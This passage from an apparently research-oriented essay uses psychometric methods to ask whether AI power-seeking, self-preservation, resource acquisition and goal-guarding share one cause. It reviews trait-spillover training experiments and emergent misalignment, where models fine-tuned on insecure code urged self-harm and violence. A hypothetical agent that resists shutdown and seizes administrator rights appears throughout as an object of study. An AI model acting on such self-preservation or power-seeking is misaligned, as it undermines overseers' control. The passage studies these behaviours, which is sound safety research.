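Holding the source fixed is the most direct test. In the equation above, if $\eta$ cannot move, training can change only $\alpha_1$, and the other behaviors do not change. In a language model, researchers can attempt this by projection during training, but they must hold the whole source fixed. If they fix only half of it, the other half will still produce spillover, and a real common cause will look like a network.

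Symmetry matters because influence can run one way. If A leads to B and B to C, forcing A changes all three, while forcing C changes only C. *Perturbation graphs, invariant causal prediction and causal relations in psychology* (2021) notes that psychologists nearly always estimate their networks from data without interventions, which makes such an order harder to detect. For the agent, administrator rights might well lead to more computing time without the reverse being true. Training is a poor way to find out, because a small step of plain gradient descent on A changes B by the same amount as an equal step on B changes A. In both cases, the change is calculated by multiplying A's sensitivity to each weight by B's and adding up the products. At first, then, training will look symmetric under any of the accounts, whichever way influence runs.

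A single source could produce the behaviors one after another if some of them appear only once the source is strong. If the thresholds are fixed, the behaviors should appear in the same order whichever one is trained. A single source with fixed thresholds therefore would not explain a result in which training on shutdown resistance brings out goal-guarding first, while training on resource acquisition brings out power-seeking first.

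The two accounts predict different results when developers take a system that is one standard deviation above average on all four behaviors and hold its power-seeking at the average. On the loop account, the other three behaviors fall from 1 to 0.77 standard deviations above average. If developers do this to every system, the correlation among those three falls from 0.49 to 0.38. On the common-cause account, the three stay at 1 and their correlation stays at 0.49.

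Persistence and recovery are weaker tests in this example. Each round of influence passes on only 3 × 0.158, or 47 percent, of a change that all four behaviors share, so the change soon dies out. The links would have to be more than twice as strong to sustain it, and the correlations would then be close to 1. A network whose links work like switches could sustain a change more easily. A trained model's weights also stay changed after training, so "the push ends" has to mean something other than stopping training, such as deleting an instruction from the prompt or training on unrelated material.

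### Interventions that change several things at once

All these tests assume that the researcher changes only one thing. Eronen and Bringmann (2021), in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, explain why this is difficult with people. On their definition, X causes Y if someone could change Y by intervening on X while other variables stay fixed, without the intervention affecting Y by any route that bypasses X. A drug trial meets this condition if the pill contains nothing else that affects recovery. An intervention that changes several variables at once is called fat-handed, and Eronen (2020) argued that interventions on psychological states typically are.

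Experimenters have to use instructions, tasks or other stimuli, and these change many things at once. Eronen and Bringmann say that no one can currently make people feel less in control without also affecting their motivation, attention or anxiety. It is also hard to check what an intervention changed, because the measurements are indirect too.

Research on self-control shows the difficulty. In a typical experiment, people who have just resisted eating cookies give up sooner on a hard puzzle. Researchers originally explained this as resisting using up a general supply of self-control. But resisting cookies may also make people annoyed or less motivated, and either could make them quit sooner. The effect is now in doubt, since a replication across many laboratories found a difference of only 0.04 standard deviations.

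Eronen (2018) also called such interventions soft in an earlier version of the argument, *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, meaning that they nudge a variable while its ordinary causes continue to act on it. Training a behavior is a soft intervention, whereas forcing it is a hard one. Eronen added that researchers can realistically control for other influences only by comparing groups, which leaves open what happens in an individual. This problem is smaller for AI, because researchers can copy a model exactly and intervene on only some of the copies.

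Interventions on AI systems can still be fat-handed, changing more than the intended behavior, even though researchers can inspect every weight. Examples that teach an agent to accept shutdown may also teach it to obey in general, or to write in a more submissive tone. If the agent then seeks less computing time, any of these changes could be responsible. Forcing a behavior can also have unintended effects. A researcher could edit the record of a run so that the agent appears to have taken administrator rights already, and see whether it goes on to rent more computing time. But the agent may rent more because the rights are useful, as in a network, or because the record suggests that it is the kind of agent that takes what it can. Granting the rights as an ordinary part of the task would mostly rule out the second explanation while leaving the first possible.

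### Does training one mental ability improve the others?

Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments of this kind on human abilities. If general intelligence is a common cause, practice that improves only memory should leave reasoning unchanged. If abilities help one another, better memory should eventually improve reasoning a little.

Protzko reported one such test in a 2017 conference abstract, using an experiment that trained memory and reasoning separately. Some of the training closely resembled the final tests, so higher scores could have reflected familiarity with the tests rather than greater ability. Protzko therefore estimated the effects on the latent abilities. Memory training raised memory by 0.149 and reasoning training raised reasoning by 0.051, in standardized units. Neither type of training affected the other ability or general intelligence. Extra sessions made the memory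 gains last longer, but no effects remained in any group a year after the training ended.

Larger reviews agree about transfer. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, combined 14 meta-analyses covering 332 samples and 21,968 people. Working-memory training improved other memory tasks, which are similar to the trained one (near transfer), by 0.30 standard deviations. This fell to 0.19 after they corrected for unpublished failures and counted only studies whose control group did some other demanding activity. Improvement in different abilities (far transfer) was zero after the same corrections. Gobet and Sala (2023), in *Cognitive training*, report far-transfer estimates for working-memory training, video games, music, chess and exercise games that range from 0.04 to 0.19 before correction and from −0.03 to 0.02 after. They consider the question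 settled, although 48 researchers had argued in 2019 that different programs should have different effects and that pooling them hides this.

These results are bad news for companies that sell brain training, but less damaging to mutualism than they appear. In the simulation by Van der Maas and colleagues with 16 abilities and mutual benefits of 0.05, holding one ability up by a standard deviation raises each of the others by

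$$\frac{0.05}{1-14(0.05)} \approx 0.17$$

A gain of 0.19 in memory should then raise reasoning by only about 0.03. Sala and colleagues calculate that a study needs about 175 people per group to detect an effect of 0.30 reliably. Detecting an effect of 0.03 would take more than 15,000 per group, and the median group in their data had about 20.

A better test is whether programs that improve memory more also improve reasoning more. *Can we enhance working memory?*, a 2024 meta-analysis, examined this in 33 comparisons with 2,729 people. The average effect on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, was 0.007. Each additional standard deviation of memory gain went with 0.135 more fluid intelligence (standard error 0.228). This estimate is compatible with zero, which a common cause predicts if training doesn't change the cause, and with the 0.17 from the mutualism simulation.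 The training studies do rule out large, rapid transfer, which would have been hard to explain if general intelligence were a fixed common cause.

Both accounts can also explain why gains from practice fade. Under mutualism, an ability falls back if practice raises it temporarily without changing its upper limit. A common-cause theorist would say that practice raised a specific skill that people then lost through disuse.

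When transfer does occur, it is often between tasks that overlap. *Transfer Effects of Integrated Adaptive Working Memory Training in School-Age Children* (2026) compared 29 children who received six sessions of training with 30 in an active control group and 30 who received no training. The trained children improved at exact calculation but not at estimating answers, and the study attributes the difference to how much each task relies on the trained processes. The result is tentative because the groups were small. Thomson's account of shared components would predict this difference, while the single-source and mutual-support accounts would need further assumptions to predict it.

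There are also apparent exceptions. *We Can Boost IQ* (2020) revisits an older training experiment by Kvashchev that measured results with 28 tests, many more than usual. Fluid intelligence and crystallized intelligence (acquired knowledge and skills) improved about equally. The training may have reached a common source, or it may have been fat-handed and taught both kinds of ability directly.

Researchers can agree on a result and still explain it with either account. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* (2020) considers the finding that schooling improves particular abilities with no detectable direct effect on general intelligence. If general intelligence is a cause of those abilities, schooling seems not to change it. The finding is also unsurprising if general intelligence merely emerges from abilities that affect one another, because then it isn't a separate thing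 that schooling could change directly.

### Vocabulary and reasoning in adolescence

The best-known evidence for mutual influence comes from watching abilities grow. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 on vocabulary and on matrix puzzles, in which the task is to complete a visual pattern. They tested 566 of them again about a year and a half later. They then modeled each person's gain on one test from the starting scores on both:

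$$\Delta Y_1 = \beta_1 Y_1 + \gamma_1 Y_2$$

Here $\beta_1$ measures how the starting score on a test relates to later gains on it, and is usually negative because high scorers have less room to improve. The coupling $\gamma_1$ measures whether a high score on the other test goes with a larger gain. A general-factor model has no coupling, Raymond Cattell's investment theory has coupling from reasoning to knowledge, and mutualism has coupling in both directions.

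Mutualism fit best by a wide margin. People with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning (a standardized effect of 0.203), and people who reasoned better gained more vocabulary (0.144). Kievit and colleagues suggest that words help people break a problem into parts, or that a large vocabulary makes someone look clever and leads to placement in harder classes. They think a general factor and mutual influence probably work together. *Evolving networks of human intelligence* (Savi, Marsman and van der Maas, 2021) counts the study among a growing number that favor mutualism over a general factor.

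But nobody in the study was trained, and couplings of this kind can arise without any influence. Suppose two people get the same score on the first set of puzzles, but one has a much larger vocabulary. If both tests reflect general intelligence, that person probably had a bad day with the puzzles and will do better next time. The vocabulary predicts the gain without having caused it. The size of this effect can be substantial. If different tests correlate at 0.49 because of one stable common cause, and two sittings of the same test correlate at 0.7, the false coupling is

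$$\frac{0.49(1-0.7)}{1-0.49^2} \approx 0.19$$

or about 0.25 on the scale that Kievit and colleagues used, which divides by the spread of the gains.

Sorjonen and others made this kind of objection to the study in 2023. Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026), in *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, extended the criticism to a newer study of 160 Chinese schoolchildren tested three times. They simulated data with the published correlations and fitted five models. The original type of model suggested that learning ability improves later intelligence. Two models with time reversed implied the opposite, another showed no effect, and a model with no direct influence between the abilities fit very well. These reanalyses remove much of the support that growth data seemed to give to mutual influence, though they do not show that it is absent.

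### What happens when an ability is lost

Studies of brain damage come closer to testing what happens when one ability is removed. Protzko and Colom (2021) report that damage to one small area of the cortex impairs only particular abilities. They conclude that this counts against mutualism and other network models, in which the loss of one ability should weaken the rest. They favor either a general factor alongside separate specific ones or a version of Thomson's shared components.

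The argument is strong against a tightly connected network, but against a loose one it depends on how large the effects are. The simulation with 16 abilities implies that losing two standard deviations of one ability lowers the others by only about a third of a standard deviation. Abilities may also help each other mainly while they are growing, a possibility Kievit and colleagues leave open. If so, an adult who loses some vocabulary might keep the reasoning skills that vocabulary once helped to build.

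Some lesions have general effects. *Multivariate lesion behavior mapping of general cognitive ability* used the location of brain damage in one group of patients to predict general ability in 101 new stroke patients, and the predictions correlated with measured ability at 0.42. The study identifies working memory as a key mechanism. Working memory could be part of a common source, but it could equally be the best-connected ability in a network, in which case losing it would also impair many others.

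## Do tests show that language models have traits?

The common-cause and cluster accounts both explain why related behaviors go together, so they apply to language models only if some of the models' behaviors reliably do. Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires written for people. Researchers ask a language model how strongly it agrees with statements such as "I worry about things" and combine the answers into a score. The scores often look consistent, but much of the consistency comes from how models use the answer scale, regardless of the statements' content. Tests of behavior give better evidence that models differ, though few of them check whether different behaviors are correlated.

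### Response bias

Response bias is a tendency to answer in a certain way whatever the question asks, such as agreeing with every statement. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separated it from real traits with a simple model of how respondent $i$ answers item $j$:

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

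Here $m$ is the midpoint of the answer scale, $\theta_i$ is the trait, $b_i$ is the response bias and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The keying $k_j$ is +1 if agreeing with the item shows more of the trait, as with "I worry about things" for neuroticism, and −1 if it shows less, as with "I keep my cool".

On a scale from 1 to 5, an anxious person might answer 5 to a statement about worrying and 1 to a statement about keeping cool. A model that answers 4 to everything has a bias of +1 relative to the midpoint and no detectable trait. It would score as neurotic on a test with only forward-keyed items (keyed +1) and as calm on a test with only reverse-keyed items (keyed −1).

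Across many respondents, the trait moves the averages for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction. If there are enough items for the noise to average out, the correlation between the two averages is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2-\sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_\theta^2}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_\theta^2$ are the variances of the bias and the trait. The bias therefore accounts for a share of $(1+\rho)/2$ of the systematic differences between respondents.

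Meyer and her co-authors gave 56 models a 300-item inventory of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and compared them with 20,993 people. Depending on the trait, the correlation ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. Bias thus explains 9 to 16 percent of the differences between people and 81 to 90 percent of the differences between models. Five of the models gave the same answer to every item, but without them the correlations still range from +0.55 to +0.74.

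The same bias can make a test look reliable. Once researchers have rescored the items so that a high score always means more of the trait, the covariance between two items is the trait variance plus the bias variance if they are keyed the same way, and the trait variance minus the bias variance if they are keyed in opposite ways. Bias therefore inflates the consistency of a test whose items are all keyed the same way and roughly cancels out in a balanced one. Meyer and colleagues checked this on 29 instruments, made up of the five personality scales and 24 measures of risk preference. Instruments with a higher proportion of reverse-keyed items tended to show lower consistency in the models' answers (a correlation of −0.95, against −0.41 in people). Instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items had reliabilities of 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally take as a sign of a coherent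 trait. On balanced instruments the consistency was close to zero. A questionnaire with only forward-keyed items would even pass Spearman's zero-tetrad test, because the bias affects every answer equally and so would be a common cause of the answers even without the trait.

Bias declined only slightly with size among the 46 open models. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones but more biased than the average person. Flattery doesn't explain the bias well, since some models lean toward the high end of the scale and others toward the low end. A trait that every model had to the same degree would not show up in these percentages, but such a trait seems unlikely because the models cluster near the midpoint of all five traits, which is where the estimate falls when a model's answers don't depend on the items' content.

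### Do human factor structures hold for models?

Psychologists use confirmatory factor analysis to test a structure they specified in advance, such as which items measure extraversion. They can then check for measurement invariance, which holds when the items relate to the trait in the same way in two groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, apply this check to people and language models and report that a standard personality test fails it. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes similar results by Peereboom and others, in which the structures in models' answers bore little resemblance to the human ones.

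*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) objects that invariance is hard to achieve even between human cultures, so its absence reveals little about models. This is a fair reason not to conclude that models have no traits, but it doesn't justify reading a model's extraversion score as extraversion. The format of the test may also matter. *From Prompts to Constructs* mentions a method that infers values from a model's free text and that largely recovered the structure psychologists find in human values.

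When researchers look for any structure in models' answers, they find a strong factor that matches no human trait. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models. One principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, accounted for 47.1 percent of the differences between models. Models at one end agreed more with statements about feelings, bodily sensations and other inner experience, and less with socially desirable statements. Models' answers to many of these items differed less when they were told to answer as a typical human, which suggests that models differ in their willingness to claim experiences as their own. Six properties of the items, including inner-experience content and social desirability, explained only 22 percent of the variation in how strongly items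 related to the component, so willingness to claim experiences is only part of the explanation.

### What models report and what they do

If one internal source shaped both a model's self-description and its behavior, the two should correlate. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models personality questionnaires and a set of behavioral tasks, including a card game that measures risk-taking and a sycophancy test that checked whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed. Only about 24 percent of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those went in the direction found in people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Instructing a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but had little effect on sycophancy.

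Broad traits are weak predictors in people too, with correlations to specific behaviors rarely above 0.20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked 11 models about the exact behavior to be tested, for example whether they intended to flip cards carefully in the card game. When the questions and the test were in the same conversation, the answers correlated with behavior at about 0.40 on average across risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy, which is similar to the human figure for intentions, while Big Five scores still did not predict behavior.

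Kocielnik and colleagues distinguish two possible reasons for such a correlation. In common-cause coupling, a stable state of the model shapes both the answers and the behavior. In context priming, the answers stay in the conversation and influence what the model does next, which is the kind of direct effect a network model describes. A correlation caused by priming should disappear when the questionnaire and the task take place in separate conversations. The sycophancy correlation did disappear, falling from 0.47 to −0.07, but the honesty correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53.

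Honesty is therefore the better candidate for a common cause, but the cause need not be a trait. Each correlation is across 54 runs of the same model, which differed in random seed, system prompt (standing instructions), questionnaire wording and temperature (how random the output is). Any common cause must also differ between runs, and it could be the system prompt, which the separate conversations in each run shared.

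Questionnaires written for humans may cover the wrong things for models. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about typical behaviors of language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. The answers formed five consistent factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. This consistency does not necessarily contradict Meyer and colleagues, even though about half the direct statements were reverse-keyed, because the factor analysis was also used to choose which items to keep and which direction to score them in, which makes consistency easier to obtain. The scores hardly predicted behavior. Their average correlation with ratings by 151 people, who read samples of the models' ordinary answers, was 0.09. The highest correlation was 0.40, for verbosity,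 but with only 25 models even that is compatible with zero.

### Can behavioral tests find traits that questionnaires miss?

The ratings Contreras collected also support a reply to this skepticism. A panel of three AI models judged the same five qualities, and its ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.51 on average and at 0.63 for guardedness. Observers could evidently see differences between models that the models' own answers didn't reveal. For example, human raters judged Llama 4 Maverick much more guarded than average, though its own answers described it as slightly less guarded than average.

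Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, tested behavior more systematically, with 3,200 scenarios covering 20 tendencies such as organization, obedience and financial risk-taking. Each scenario offered two sensible courses of action, so a model couldn't simply pick the respectable one. Depending on the type of scenario, the model said what it would do itself, advised a user or carried out a task. When scenarios of one type were split in half, the two halves gave nearly the same profile of 20 scores for a model, with an average correlation of 0.93. Across types, the correlation averaged 0.76 and ranged from 0.37 to 0.97. A model's behavior is repeatable within one type of scenario, but a model that gives cautious advice may act less cautiously when it carries out a task.

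These correlations compare the shape of each model's profile only with itself, so they would be just as high if all the models had the same profile. They also don't show which tendencies occur together. Liu and colleagues profiled nine models, and with that few, a correlation of 0.5 between two tendencies would have a standard error of about 0.27.

Stronger evidence that models differ comes from a much simpler task. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on qualities such as pleasantness, concreteness and morality, collecting about 75 million ratings. They divided the variation into what all models agree on, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, random noise, and each model's particular reactions to particular words. These reactions made up 16.9 percent of the variation on average, far more than chance would produce.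 A model's unusual ratings on one quality were also easier to predict from its own ratings on other qualities than from those of other models. But a model can react to thousands of words in its own way without being more cautious or ambitious than other models, and nobody has yet shown that these reactions predict how the model behaves.

Behavioral tests can also suffer from response bias. In a choice between lotteries, a model may prefer whichever option is labeled "B". Meyer and colleagues found that bias was larger on the risk measures, which included such tasks, than on the personality scales. One of their gambling tasks is hard to interpret because the position of the risky option coincided with whether the gambles involved gains or losses, which people often treat differently. It is still good practice to vary the label and position of the option that would reveal the trait. A shutdown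 test could likewise include some cases where complying means doing nothing and others where it means running a command.

### Which population?

Factor analysis needs many cases that differ from one another, and the result depends on what those cases are. Researchers have used different models, one model playing many characters, and repeated runs of one model.

A factor found by comparing different models describes how those models differ from each other. The models are not independent cases, because many share a developer, training data or an ancestor. Contreras tested whether the factors depended on any one developer by leaving out each of 17 developers in turn. Most factors persisted, but without OpenAI's four models, the verbosity factor's similarity to the original fell to 0.61, on a scale where 0.95 counts as equivalent. A factor that depends this much on one company's models may reflect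 that company's training methods.

Researchers can generate as many cases as they want by having a model play characters. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave models facts about real people and had them answer as those people would. One model's answers fell into the five Big Five groups with every kind of prompt, but no comparison between people and their digital twins showed that items were tied to their traits equally strongly in both. The ties were often stronger in the twins. Zhang and Ma also warn that a prompt rarely changes only one thing, since telling a model that it is 65 may also suggest retirement, poorer health and a different income. A factor found this way shows which characteristics the model associates with one another, probably from human text, and the model's own conduct may be organized quite differently.

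Running one model repeatedly is the closest test of what happens inside it, but the answers often vary too little. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models for advice on dilemmas and sampled each answer 20 times. Even on dilemmas where people split evenly, a model recommended the same action in more than 91 percent of its answers on average. The variance in those recommendations is at most a third of what an even split would give, and much of it may be sampling noise. Comparing models doesn't fully solve the problem, because different models also agreed at least 83 percent of the time.

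Pooling models and runs can also inflate the sample size. The first half of Contreras's data had 15 runs of each of 25 models, or 375 rows, but runs of the same model are far too similar to count as separate respondents. Contreras therefore weighted each row by 1/15, for an effective sample of 25. Researchers can create variation themselves by training copies of one model in different ways, and a factor found among those copies is closer to evidence about causes.

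### The general factor of capability

The clearest example of a factor across models is in ability. Models that do well on one benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks, tend to do well on others. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed scores from July 2026 for 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, ranging from scientific knowledge to paid professional work. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the first principal component explained 79.4 percent of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that explained 75 percent of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Both studies used the same leaderboard, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In people, the first component of a set of mental tests typically explains 40 to 60 percent of the variance.

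Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the factor that seems to be a general intelligence producing all of a model's scores is largely a stand-in for the model's size. Models with more weights and more training do better at almost everything, a regularity with no counterpart in human populations. Zhu reports that when Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicts, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

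Developers seldom publish the sizes of leading models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. Date alone accounted for about half the variation in the general factor. After the adjustment, the factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. The change is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from a 5-point increase to a 33-point decrease.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives more reasons why models aren't like a random sample of people. They learn from overlapping text, each generation is built to improve on the last, and companies train with the well-known benchmarks in mind. Krakauer also found that the first component's share fell from 92 percent in 2023 and early 2024 to 64 percent after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. But those figures come from eight and four models, respectively, and Zhu's much larger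 sample still has a dominant factor.

None of this shows which mechanisms a model contains. More training could improve separate mechanisms for arithmetic and translation, or strengthen a single mechanism that both use. In the second case, adjusting for size would remove the effect of a real internal cause, and the remaining correlation would understate that effect. Adjusting a power-seeking factor for which company developed the model would carry the same risk.

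## When one behavior is trained, which others change?

Training a language model toward one behavior usually changes several others, and different models tend to change in similar ways. This holds for ordinary traits, such as cooperation, and for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples misbehaves on unrelated subjects. The results do not suggest that all these changes have a single source. In the broadest experiment so far, power-seeking rose and fell with resource acquisition but not with self-preservation. Holding a suspected source fixed is the most direct test in the table of predictions, but none of the experiments did this.

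### Raising 24 traits one at a time

Hunter and colleagues published the broadest experiment in October 2026. They measured 24 traits, including agreeableness, risk-taking, power-seeking, claiming to be sentient and readiness to help with harmful requests. For each trait, they assembled at least 150 questions whose answers could reveal it, and another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100.

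The study raised each trait in four ways. In the first, a system prompt told the model to show the trait. In the second, the prompt included eight example answers that demonstrated it. The third was supervised fine-tuning on 50 such answers. The fourth was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question. The reward was the judge's score for the trait.

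Only Qwen3.5-9B, a small post-trained model, received all four treatments. Its base version received no system prompts, and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, a much larger model, received no example answers in its prompts. The researchers measured all 24 traits after each of the 240 runs.

They define the spillover from trait A to trait B as the change in B after they raised A:

$$S(A\to B)=z_B(\text{model with }A\text{ raised})-z_B(\text{original model})$$

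$$z_B=\frac{1}{\sigma_B}\,\operatorname{mean}\Big[\log\frac{q}{1-q}\Big],\qquad q=\frac{s+0.5}{101}$$

Here $s$ is the judge's score for one answer, the mean is taken over the test questions for B, and $\sigma_B$ is the standard deviation of the logarithms across questions and versions of the model. The logarithm stretches the ends of the scale, so small differences among very low or very high scores still count. Before dividing by $\sigma_B$, a rise from 50 to 60 adds 0.4 and a rise from 90 to 100 adds 3.1. The researchers excluded 24 runs in which the target trait rose by less than 0.2.

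In the median run, the other traits changed on average 0.27 times as much as the target. For four behaviors that correlate at 0.49, the earlier calculations gave ratios of 0.33 for a shared source, 0.23 for a causal loop and 0.49 for many small shared components. We can't use the observed ratio to choose between these accounts, because it averages over all the other traits, most of which nobody expected to belong together. It also counts changes in either direction as positive, so random noise increases it.

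The ratio also stayed between 0.20 and 0.31 for every method, including system prompts. Prompts change no weights, so the calculation about gradient descent cannot explain their spillover. A simpler explanation, which covers both training and prompting, is that text that conveys one trait usually conveys others too.

The pattern of spillover was similar across models. Results on two models predicted those on the third with a rank correlation of 0.71 for fine-tuning, 0.83 for system prompts, 0.63 for GRPO and 0.54 for examples in the prompt. This agreement is less impressive because all three models learned each trait from the same 50 answers. The correlations were lower between methods. The effects of system prompts predicted those of fine-tuning with a correlation of 0.58, and the effects of GRPO did so with a correlation of only 0.42. If raising a trait always meant strengthening the same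 internal source, the other traits that change with it should not depend so much on the method. The methods probably changed different things, as fat-handed interventions do.

Fine-tuning on cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62, and it made the models less agreeable. A forecast based on correlations among human traits had predicted the opposite. Across all pairs of traits, such forecasts correlated with the results at only 0.32. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, which could read the questions but not the results, correlated at 0.35, and the three models' forecasts of their own changes correlated at about 0.24.

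### Effects that run one way

If two traits support each other equally, raising either should change the other by a similar amount. With GRPO, the effect of training one trait on another had a correlation of 0.56 with the reverse effect. With supervised fine-tuning, the correlation was only 0.18. For example, training the models to be spiteful raised power-seeking by 0.43, but training them to seek power raised spitefulness by only 0.12. Training them to be honest and humble lowered narcissism by 0.59, while training them to be narcissistic barely changed honesty and humility.

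A network theorist could read these results as one-way influence between behaviors, but the prediction about symmetry concerned forcing a behavior. Small steps of plain gradient descent would look symmetric under any account, so something else must have made fine-tuning so asymmetric, most likely the training answers. A spiteful answer may well include a grab for power, while an answer about gaining power need not contain spite. GRPO partly avoids this problem because the model learns from its own answers, though reinforcement learning may also differ in other ways.

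### Changes that happen whatever the target

Much of the spillover is unrelated to the trait the researchers tried to raise. They call this part drift and estimate it as a trait's average change across all runs that targeted other traits. Drift alone predicted the spillover from fine-tuning at 0.58, as well as system prompts did and better than any forecast by Claude. Whichever trait was trained, Qwen3.5-9B tended to claim sentience more often, refuse fewer harmful requests and show less concern for the user.

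Hunter and colleagues also fine-tuned each model three times on answers that targeted no particular trait. The resulting changes resembled the drift, with a correlation of 0.46. In Qwen3.5-9B, the drift pointed strongly toward the model's base version (0.88), so fine-tuning seems to undo part of the earlier post-training. This is in a sense a common cause of many changes, but it is a side effect of training, not the source of any one trait. Researchers who trained a model only on power-seeking could easily confuse the two.

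Drift can explain only part of the asymmetry. If it accounted for 0.58², or about 34 percent, of the variation in spillover and the rest were perfectly symmetric, the correlation between the two directions should be around 0.66, far above the observed 0.18.

In an earlier version of the study, the researchers looked for drift inside the network. They trained 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, one for each trait, and recorded how the activations shifted on neutral prompts. In all 276 pairs of copies, the two shifts pointed in broadly similar directions, and about half the length of a typical shift lay along one shared axis.

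### Power-seeking without self-preservation

The researchers then used factor analysis to see which traits changed together across runs. They kept the 19 traits with clear counterparts in human psychology, treated each successful run as a survey respondent, and subtracted each method's average change so that drift would not dominate. There were 73 to 89 runs per model. Three factors explained about half the variance, and each closely matched its counterparts in the other models, with similarity scores of at least 0.92, where 0.95 counts as equivalent.

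The first factor combines narcissism (a loading of 0.86), claims of superintelligence (0.85), risk-taking (0.83), power-seeking (0.81) and sycophancy (0.73). Resource acquisition loads more weakly, at 0.51. The second factor has agreeableness and care for the user at one end and punitiveness at the other. The third consists mainly of honesty and humility, cooperation, and rule-based ethics.

Self-preservation belongs to none of the factors. Its largest average loading is −0.07, on the second factor. This is surprising because Hunter and colleagues had named power-seeking and self-preservation as an example of two traits that are related by nature. The loadings are averaged over three models, so larger loadings in single models may have canceled out. But the test can detect changes in self-preservation, since training models to claim sentience raised it by 1.10 and training in rule-based ethics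 raised it by 0.57.

This is evidence against a single source for everything an observer would call the hypothetical agent's drive for power. The first factor alone implies a correlation of 0.41 (0.81 × 0.51) between power-seeking and resource acquisition. If the same source also produced shutdown resistance, self-preservation should have had a substantial loading too. Even for resource acquisition, the factor explains only 26 percent (0.51²) of the variance. The factor looks more like grandiosity than a drive to gather means, because narcissism and claims of superintelligence have the highest loadings.

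The evidence covers only what a model writes in short answers, not what it does with administrator rights, and none of the tests covers goal-guarding. A factor captures only what several traits share, so the factors could miss a direct link between power-seeking and self-preservation. Hunter and colleagues ran each condition once, so the variation between runs is unknown. They relied mainly on one judge, although a second judge's scores for 1,200 answers correlated with the first judge's at 0.92.

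The most serious problem is that the training answers never showed just one trait. The researchers removed questions whose sample answers revealed too much about other traits, but they acknowledge that no natural answer shows only one. A language model writing sample answers for power-seeking may also make them boastful. If so, grandiosity and power-seeking would rise together because of how that model writes, and the common cause would lie in the training text. A side experiment shows that such writing habits carry over. When the researchers trained a Llama model on ordinary answers from Qwen3-8B, its traits shifted toward Qwen's, with a correlation of 0.90. With answers from two other models, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.38, the second no better than chance.

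### Broad misalignment from narrow training

Emergent misalignment is the best-known case of spillover. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 and again in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which the assistant answered programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. The examples contained nothing about violence or politics, but the fine-tuned model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*).

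In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. If writing insecure code led directly to other misconduct, as a simple network account holds, the control should have had the same effect. The broad misalignment apparently depended on what the code implied about the assistant, which fits a shared cause better. A network theorist could reply that the two datasets teach different behaviors, because only the original involves harming users without their knowledge.

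Framing also matters for other kinds of data. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained a Qwen model on false statements with no harmful content. As the wrong answers to mathematics problems became more absurd, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 percent to over 60 percent. They then taught the model false versions of recent events using two sets of training data. One set came from a model instructed to assert the falsehood and never admit it, and the other from a model given a coherent story in which the falsehood was true. For 11 of 12 events, the data generated with the story caused less misalignment, although the false claim was the same.

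### A misalignment rate is an index

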